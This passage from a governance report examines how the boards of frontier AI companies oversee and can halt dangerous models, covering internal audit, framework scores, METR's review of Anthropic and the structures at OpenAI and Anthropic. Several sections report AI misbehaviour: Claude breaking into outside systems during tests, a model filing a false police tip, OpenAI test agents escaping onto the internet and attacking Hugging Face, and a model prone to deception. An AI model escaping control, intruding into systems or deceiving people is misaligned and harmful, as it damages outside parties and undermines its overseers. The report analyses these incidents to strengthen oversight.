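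Schuett cites studies linking internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These studies are weak support for using internal audit against catastrophic risk, because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors and because fraud leaves a trail that accountants have long experience of following. The better argument is that internal audit costs little compared with training a model and that other industries already know how to do it. Schuett calls it an "obvious first step", which seems right, though he warns that management can capture the auditors and that they add friction.

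Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what the team would do. They found that outside checks mostly cover particular abilities and safeguards, such as whether a model can deceive its testers. There was little evidence of anyone checking how a whole company governs risk or whether it complies with its own safety framework. They separate three subjects for an audit:

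| Subject | Example of a question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Did the test bring out the model's full ability? | Quickly, as people find new ways to prompt or attack it | High, and it can delay a release |
| The systems around it | Would the logs show who had used the model, and for what? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the score reach the board on time, and did anyone overrule the stop? | Slowest | Low |

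A company could hire its own auditors, outsource the work or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see the most promise in a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. They also want some subjects audited more often than others. Major models came out about every 110 days when they wrote, so an auditor who examined models once a year would miss two out of three. A yearly audit of who may overrule a decision to stop could be enough if the rules had not changed.

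The most obvious objection is that auditors who can read model code and security logs can leak them, and that their accounts give thieves more targets. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access for limited periods, or having them work in a closed environment. The board can avoid much of the problem by starting with an audit of governance, because an auditor doesn't need a model's weights to find out when an email about the model's score arrived.

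Skills are harder to deal with. The people best able to judge a virus test often work for the company that made the model, for a rival, or for one of the few groups that test models for both. An auditor without that expertise could end up box-ticking, confirming that everyone had followed the procedure for a useless test. A board could reduce this risk by asking auditors to start from a few raw results and trace each one to the paper the directors saw. Even if every form was complete, the company would then find it harder to explain away a 68 that had been reported to directors as "close to the threshold".

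### What the companies' policies promise

SaferAI, the research group whose staff developed the cybercrime risk estimates, has made the most detailed comparison of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from a model framework that SaferAI had published earlier, which drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries.

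Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion:

| Subject | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
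| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance, which includes board oversight, decision-making and audit, has the widest gap. Stelling and colleagues think this may be because companies can copy governance practices from other industries but still have to invent some methods of analyzing AI risk. If so, the low median is hard to excuse, because steps such as appointing a risk officer don't require new science.

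Eight of the 12 frameworks scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, because the frameworks relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over important steps such as pausing development. A director reading such a framework might not learn when the company would stop or who would have to tell the board.

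These scores are based on companies' documents, so they are weak evidence of conduct. A company with excellent internal auditors would still score zero if its framework did not mention them, and a company could score well on promises it ignored. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scores involve judgment, so a difference of a few points between two companies probably means nothing. The zeros are more informative, since a company that had a risk officer with real power would have little reason to leave the role out of its framework.

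At least one score, Anthropic's 34%, is out of date because it is for a policy the company replaced in February 2026. The new policy still gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a central role.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine what a company does as well as what it promises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, run in early 2026, on the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. That autumn, METR examined Anthropic alone, in much more depth, to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

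The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the internal data included training measurements, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's data about them.

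Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Their main published evidence was a combined benchmark score that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

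Directors could easily get a different impression from other true figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both this estimate and the overall rate of progress could be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Better models come from new methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, new methods have to arrive two or three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy discoveries run out. A board might panic if it saw only the staff poll, or not realize how much of the work had already changed if it saw only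 the overall rate.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, particularly for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but redacting for this reason also lets a company decide which evidence against it becomes public. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

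Directors can still read an unredacted version, and internal auditors could check the evidence for them without publishing anything. The two checks work well together because METR can tell the public that a problem exists, and internal auditors can show the board exactly what it is.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the level in its threshold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative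 than "less than two".

So the public report understated the acceleration, although the sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. By writing "not yet", Anthropic turned an estimate that straddled the threshold into a plain no, much as the manager did in the invented company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

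The request for access may have been as useful as METR's review, because a company that knows an outsider will read its files has a good reason to read them first. Over the summer, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling files for METR, it noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

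But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's public purpose, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A board that wants a dependable check should hire the evaluators itself and write their access into a contract, so that management has to explain any refusal.

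### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

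The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described it and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact, and said it had notified each government agency involved. The incident is still a useful test of escalation, because nobody at the company had an obvious motive to hide it.

Most of the 81-day delay between the false tip and the call to the police came before anyone could have reported the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, at least 62 days passed before discovery, and at most 19 between discovery and the call. A rule requiring staff to report incidents within 24 hours would have shortened the delay by less than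 three weeks.

Directors should ask how long the company took to notice each incident and how long it then took to report it. The time to notice matters because a reporting deadline that starts only when someone notices an incident gives the company no reason to look harder, and may even discourage it from looking. Directors do not need to see every incident form, but if the typical time to notice grew from three days to 60, they would know that their other reports were incomplete.

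### How quickly a report goes out of date

Slow reporting costs more when the models improve quickly. METR measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The formula for growth over a number of months is:

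growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a director's last report would compare with the current models like this:

| Age of the report | Growth since then | Time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 272 hours |

If a board reviewed the subject once a year, models would go from doing about three days' work to almost seven weeks' work between reviews. Quarterly meetings are much better, but the papers are already old when directors read them. If testing finished six weeks before a meeting, the figures would be four and a half months old by the day before the next one, and time horizons would have grown 2.4-fold. Over the 81 days of the Philadelphia delay, time horizons would have grown by about two-thirds.

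The calculation shows how fast a description of the models goes out of date, but time horizon doesn't measure danger. A model that can do twice as much programming is not necessarily twice as good at helping someone make a virus, and a company's risk tends to jump when it finishes a new model instead of rising smoothly. A board would have to track the results of its company's own tests for dangerous capabilities to know how fast the risk was growing.

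Frequent testing also reduces the number of models that an abort threshold halts wrongly. In the earlier example, allowing for a gain of 4 points between tests meant wrongly halting 29% of models with a true score of 65. If the company tested three times as often, a model could gain only about 1.3 points between tests. The company could then raise the stop level from about 63 to 65.4, and would halt about 14% of those models.

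Directors do not need reports as often as tests are run if the stop is automatic. When the head of safety must cut off access at 67 whatever the directors think, a late report does not keep a dangerous model running. Late reports do the most harm at companies where only the chief executive or the board can order a stop and management controls what the directors know. Some of OpenAI's former directors say that management misled them before the events of 2023.

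### What an urgent report would contain

Directors should hear some news without waiting for a meeting. The clearest case is a test score above its warning level. Others include a serious unintended action by a model, a safeguard that has stopped working, a refusal to give outside testers what they asked for, and any proposal to change a test while its score is above the warning level.

The report should be short enough to read on a phone. In the invented company, where the warning level on the virus test is 60, it might contain this:

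| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A new model scored 62 on the virus-making test. The stop level is 67. |
| Uncertainty | The likely range is 57 to 67, so the model may be at the stop level already. |
| Times | The test ended at 14:00 on 2 March, the testers saw the score at 15:10, and directors received this report at 18:00. |
| Limits of the test | Outside testers had four days and could not retrain the model. |
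| Who can use the model | 300 employees and no customers |
| Action so far | The head of safety has cut access to 40 employees. |
| Disagreement | The head of research thinks the model had seen some of the questions in training. The testers do not. |
| Decision needed | Whether to continue training before a retest, by 5 March |
| Attached | The testers' own report, which management has not edited |

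The row on disagreement is probably the most useful, since people remove it first when they want a paper to look finished. The testers should send the report to the board chair and the chief executive at the same time. Management can reply, but in a separate note.

Executives may object that directors would get so many alerts that they would stop reading them. That depends on how often harmless models cross the warning level. On the invented test, measured scores average 5 points below the true score, with a standard error of 5 points, so a model with a true score of 55 has about a 2% chance of reaching 60. A company that ran five such tests a month on models like that would send its directors one or two false alarms a year.

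## Who has the power to stop

A director who learns in time that a model is dangerous may still lack the authority to stop it. That authority consists of four powers, which AI companies often give to different people. The weakest is a right to be consulted, which requires management to seek advice but not to follow it. A veto over releases can keep a finished model from customers. A power to halt training or internal use also covers unreleased models. The power to dismiss the chief executive gives its holder some influence over everything else, but using it is a slow and drastic way to stop one model.

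A committee that can only veto releases can't intervene when a model is dangerous during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its security tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that investigators found around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. They also found that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

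### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the company's equity, according to Stokel-Walker. Its control comes from a special class of shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both reviewed the change. They agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four that bear directly on stopping a model:

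- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
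- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The rule about the mission is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations. An OpenAI director who kept a dangerous model on sale to protect revenue would violate the company's charter. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so a director could argue that a particular launch was an ordinary business matter.

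The committee's power to halt a release also differs from an abort threshold because the committee can choose whether to use it. It can stop a model that has passed every test, which is useful when the tests are poor. But a model that has failed a test can still be released if the members disagree or are slow to act.

It is less clear whether the committee can halt training. The memorandum gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which suggests that it can, but the most drastic measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The contract that would settle the question is not public. An approval right also works better for releases, because management must ask before launching a model, whereas a training run continues until someone intervenes.

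These commitments can be enforced from outside the company to some extent. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit". Her office and California's both planned to monitor the company every quarter. That is often enough for them to notice if the committee loses its independence, but a dangerous model could go from first test to release between two meetings.

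The foundation could also try to weaken the committee. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but material changes to that authority require only advance notice to the attorney general. An attorney general who objected would presumably have to persuade a court that the change broke the agreement.

### The chief executive decides first

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The company's committee can intervene after that, so its power depends on learning about the problem and having time to understand it.

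The committee's members are part-time directors. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four under Zico Kolter, who also leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, the other original members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must provide the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, so the committee could probably get more help if it insisted.

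Most of the people who are supposed to check the company also sit on its board. In September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't, so if the committee's membership had not changed, three of its four members served on both boards. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for a second foundation-only director within a year. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. He can observe the company's board but has no vote on it.

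Directors who sit on both boards know what is happening inside the company, but they are unlikely to provide an independent second opinion, since they would have to veto a launch in one meeting after approving it in another. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The foundation has its own reason to want profits. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose nearly $20 billion, about 20 times the minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. Its directors will know about that loss when they decide about safety, though they may not let it affect their decision.

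### Has OpenAI's committee used its power?

The committee has used its authority, according to Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, and that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times. He also said the company had not pushed back.

This is fairly good evidence that management takes the committee seriously. But Kolter's published testimony does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request that management accepts is also weak evidence of what would happen if Altman badly wanted to launch a model and the committee refused. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release over his objection.

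OpenAI's most visible stops came later in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

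In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jackson treats the decision as the company's own and credits OpenAI for it, but thinks no private company should be the one to decide.

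These stops suggest that OpenAI's management was willing to give up some revenue for safety. They are weak evidence about the committee because its role in them is unclear. OpenAI did announce that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Astra case also shows how much discretion management keeps over training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and listed safeguards such as isolated testing environments, but Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without first adding Critical-level safeguards to the framework. OpenAI could reply that it had specified them elsewhere. Someone outside management should probably have decided whether that satisfied the rule before the run restarted.

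OpenAI's commitment to stop development at the Critical level may not be legally binding either. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework omits the commitment. OpenAI could therefore break the commitment without violating the framework it uses to comply with SB 53.

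### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors, but it has no committee that approves models. Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
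| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that only Class A shares were for sale in November's offering. If every other shareholder voted against the founders on a general matter, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. They can therefore choose the three directors the trust does not choose.

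The trust chooses the other four directors. If those four agreed that a model was too dangerous, they could outvote the founders' three directors and order management to stop training the model or withdraw it. They could also dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The founders could not use their ordinary votes to remove the four for doing so. At a company with a single controlling shareholder, that shareholder could remove directors who did the same.

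The trustees also have less reason to protect profits than OpenAI's foundation does. Anthropic says they hold no equity in the company (Anthropic (2026)). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees, and current ones may favor people who think like them.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In October it added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees' main job is to pick directors, so they don't need to be able to run a virus test, but they do need to recognize when those directors have misjudged one.

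The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

Suppose Amodei had wanted to keep selling a model that year, and the trust's directors had all wanted to withdraw it:

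| Trust's directors on the board | Vote to withdraw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 to 3 | Anthropic withdraws the model |
| Three, with one seat empty | 3 to 3 | Amodei breaks the tie, and sales continue |

Directors would not necessarily vote in blocs, and the tie-break did not apply when the chief executive had a conflict of interest, presumably including a vote on his own dismissal. Still, the trust went more than four months without the majority that was supposed to be its main power. A deadline for filling the seat, or a rule that a tie on a safety question means stopping, would have prevented this.

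### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, shareholders could not take away the trust's shares by vote alone. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the certificate, found that Class T shares would last until the trust agreed to convert them. loops found the same protection in the September 2026 version.

The agreement that created the trust had a weak point. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a "failsafe" that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the agreement by early October, so outsiders could not check how large that supermajority had to be.

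Mowshowitz says that after the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the limited matters on which employees' Class E shares can vote. He also says the trust will take control once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several groups must agree.

Giving employees a part in the override protects the trust against founders acting alone, but less well against a popular founder. Employees who own Anthropic shares would lose money if the trust's directors withdrew a best-selling model, and many would probably trust the founders' judgment over that of directors they had never met. Some might side with the trust because they had seen the test results. An override vote would at least take time to organize, and the model would stay off the market until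 then.

### Does anyone at Anthropic have to approve a release?

No published Anthropic document clearly requires the board or the trust to approve individual models. The board can overrule the executives who normally decide, but it would have to raise the matter itself.

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. The trust could probably stop a model release only indirectly. Its shares carry no votes on general matters, and Anthropic has written that it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. If the trust's own directors refused to stop a model, the trustees would have to replace them and wait for a new board to vote.

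The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions. Under the certificate in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. An earlier certificate gave the trust five days to respond to a sale of shares carrying at least half the votes. That is enough time for the trustees to talk to their directors, but it would be very little time to find new ones.

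Anthropic could fill much of this gap without changing its share classes. Its board could require management to bring it every model that scored above a warning level, and could send the trustees the same papers. The trustees would then know whether their directors had faced a hard decision and how each had voted.

### Companies with a controlling shareholder

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together have about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. As shareholders, none of them can order a board to release a model. But directors who refused would know that these shareholders could replace them with people who would agree.

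Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives, which makes the problem worse. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to elect a board that would rehire him. The dismissal might still delay a release for a few weeks, and the publicity could attract regulators' attention.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to councils of company employees, such as the AGI Safety Council. On Alphabet's board, AI risk would naturally fall to the audit and compliance committee, which also oversees the company's accounts. In 2024 Alphabet's directors opposed a shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to that committee's charter, and the proposal failed.

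Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so no one person can remove its directors for opposing the chief executive. The board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees the company's work on responsible AI, along with subjects such as climate and human rights. This oversight is not the same as a veto over models.

This table compares who holds the four powers besides management, which makes the first decision at every company:

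| Company | Consulted | Can veto a release | Can halt training or internal use | Can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The committee or the company's board | The company's board, and perhaps the committee | The company's board, which the foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | The trust, on certain major transactions | The board | The board | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace |
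| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board, if Page and Brin accept it |
| Meta | Unclear | The board | The board | The board, if Zuckerberg accepts it |
| Microsoft | The board's public policy committee, on general policy | The board | The board | The board |
| xAI | Unclear | SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board, if Musk accepts it |

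"The board" appears so often in the table because company law gives every board these powers by default. Only OpenAI has given a separate body an explicit veto over releases. No company in the table has clearly given such a body the power to halt training, which is a serious gap after the Hugging Face attack.

### Would a mandatory safety committee help?

Fan and Nguyen proposed in 2025 that AI companies should have to set up a safety committee. The audit committee is a good precedent. A legal requirement would also reach companies whose leaders would never create a safety committee voluntarily.

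The effect would vary greatly between companies. OpenAI already has a committee, so the law would mainly prevent the company from abolishing it. Anthropic, whose trust doesn't review releases and whose board isn't required to, would have to name directors responsible for deciding about dangerous models. At Microsoft, the subject would no longer have to share a committee's time with climate policy.

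At Meta and xAI, a committee alone would change much less. Its members could veto a release, but the controlling shareholder could then replace them. A law requiring such a committee would also have to protect its members, for instance by making the company get a court's permission before removing any of them within a year of a veto. Shareholders would object that this takes away a right they paid for, but without that protection the committee would have little more than a right to be consulted.

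The committee would also need its own staff and power over training and internal use. Otherwise, it could be responsible for safety without clear authority over a test that goes wrong, as OpenAI's committee may have been during the Hugging Face incident.

Even a well-protected committee may fail to act if it has to vote before anything stops. Suppose a committee has four members, each of whom has a 60% chance of wanting to stop a particular dangerous model, and any decision takes three votes. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three vote to stop is:

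4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 48%

Now suppose an abort threshold stops the model automatically, and three votes are needed to overrule it. If each member has a 40% chance of wanting to overrule, the chance that at least three do is 18%, so the model stays stopped 82% of the time. The members and their opinions are the same in both cases. In practice, members influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the default would still matter whenever the committee was divided.

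A mandatory committee would therefore work best alongside an abort threshold. Crossing the threshold would stop the model, and the committee would decide whether to let it restart. The committee could also halt a model that had passed its tests, as OpenAI's committee can.

The most reasonable objection to a committee responsible only for safety is that it would stop too many models, because the public would blame its members for a disaster but not for delaying a useful medical model by a year. This is a real drawback, but management has the opposite bias and currently makes the first decision everywhere. The full board could keep the power to overrule the committee by a large majority, with written reasons.

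A committee might also let the other directors stop paying attention, as may have happened at Silicon Valley Bank. A law that requires a safety committee should also require that committee to report every breach to the full board.

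## Whether directors would use that power

A veto over dangerous models protects nobody if directors won't use it. Whether they would depends on what they stand to lose, whether they can recognize a dangerous model when the evidence is unclear, and what they expect to happen after the vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but within a week he was reinstated and most of them had left the board.

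### Independence and expertise

For a decision about safety, a director is independent if they have no financial stake in the result, don't depend on management for their job or income, and could oppose the chief executive without harming their career. Nasdaq's definition is looser. It excludes recent employees and people who receive large payments from the company, but a director who owns many shares can still qualify. It also doesn't cover potential harm to a director's career. For example, other founders may refuse money from a venture capitalist who helped remove a popular founder.

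Expertise here means the ability to judge whether the evidence supports management's conclusion. A retired judge with no shares could be independent and still accept a reassuring score from a rushed virus test. The company's head of research would see the problem at once, but reports to the chief executive and may own shares worth millions of dollars.

Directors with both qualities are scarce, because people mostly learn about frontier models by working for the companies that build them, and those companies pay partly in shares. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, adds a requirement he calls cognitive distance, meaning that directors should see the risks differently from the people building the models. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, he thought OpenAI's 2023 board may have had too little cognitive distance because many of its members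 were AI experts. He had a similar worry about the business people who replaced them.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's foundation

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He is well qualified. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a key method for training language models, while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten people.

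In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term". He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He worries most that AI will soon automate AI research and improve itself very quickly while companies still train models to maximize reward.

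He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. He describes these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model, but a director who believes them has a much stronger reason to stop an AI model than one who thinks the danger is remote. Even if only one loss of control in ten killed most people, his first-year figure would imply a yearly risk of death roughly 40 times the level British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public.

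His independence is harder to judge. He used to work for OpenAI, which has long paid its staff partly in shares, so an outsider would want to know whether he kept any. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. On the other hand, his reputation comes from years of warning about AI, so staying silent about a dangerous model would probably hurt him more than opposing management would.

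His government work could create a different problem, a conflict of interest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) reports that he would keep his post at the Commerce Department, where he had been responsible for testing models from OpenAI and other companies. This commentary on a Chinese news site calls him the head of the department's AI testing center, while a Bloomberg headline called him an adviser. A government salary makes him less dependent on OpenAI. But if he still had a say in the tests, he could be judging a company he helps govern, and might see confidential information about its rivals. He could avoid this by staying out of the government's work on all frontier developers, though that would waste much of his expertise.

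*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that OpenAI appointed Christiano only about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second foundation-only director, and suspects a public relations move. Even if that is right, he has a vote on the committee. If its other members have not changed, the committee now has five, and only Christiano and the chair, Zico Kolter, are not on the company's board. To win a majority vote, they would need to persuade one of the three directors who serve on both boards.

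### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says the directors controlled the for-profit business but apparently owned little or none of it. On paper, they were unusually well placed to put safety ahead of profit.

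| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17th | The board dismisses Altman as chief executive and removes him as a director. Brockman resigns. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, takes over temporarily. |
| 19th | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft says that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team there. |
| 20th | About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Sutskever and Murati both sign. |
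| 22nd | OpenAI announces that Altman will return. D'Angelo is the only one of the six directors to stay on the board. |

The board gave one public reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and published no examples. News reports at the time described a conflict between directors who feared AI and executives who wanted to sell it quickly. Altman had reportedly also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

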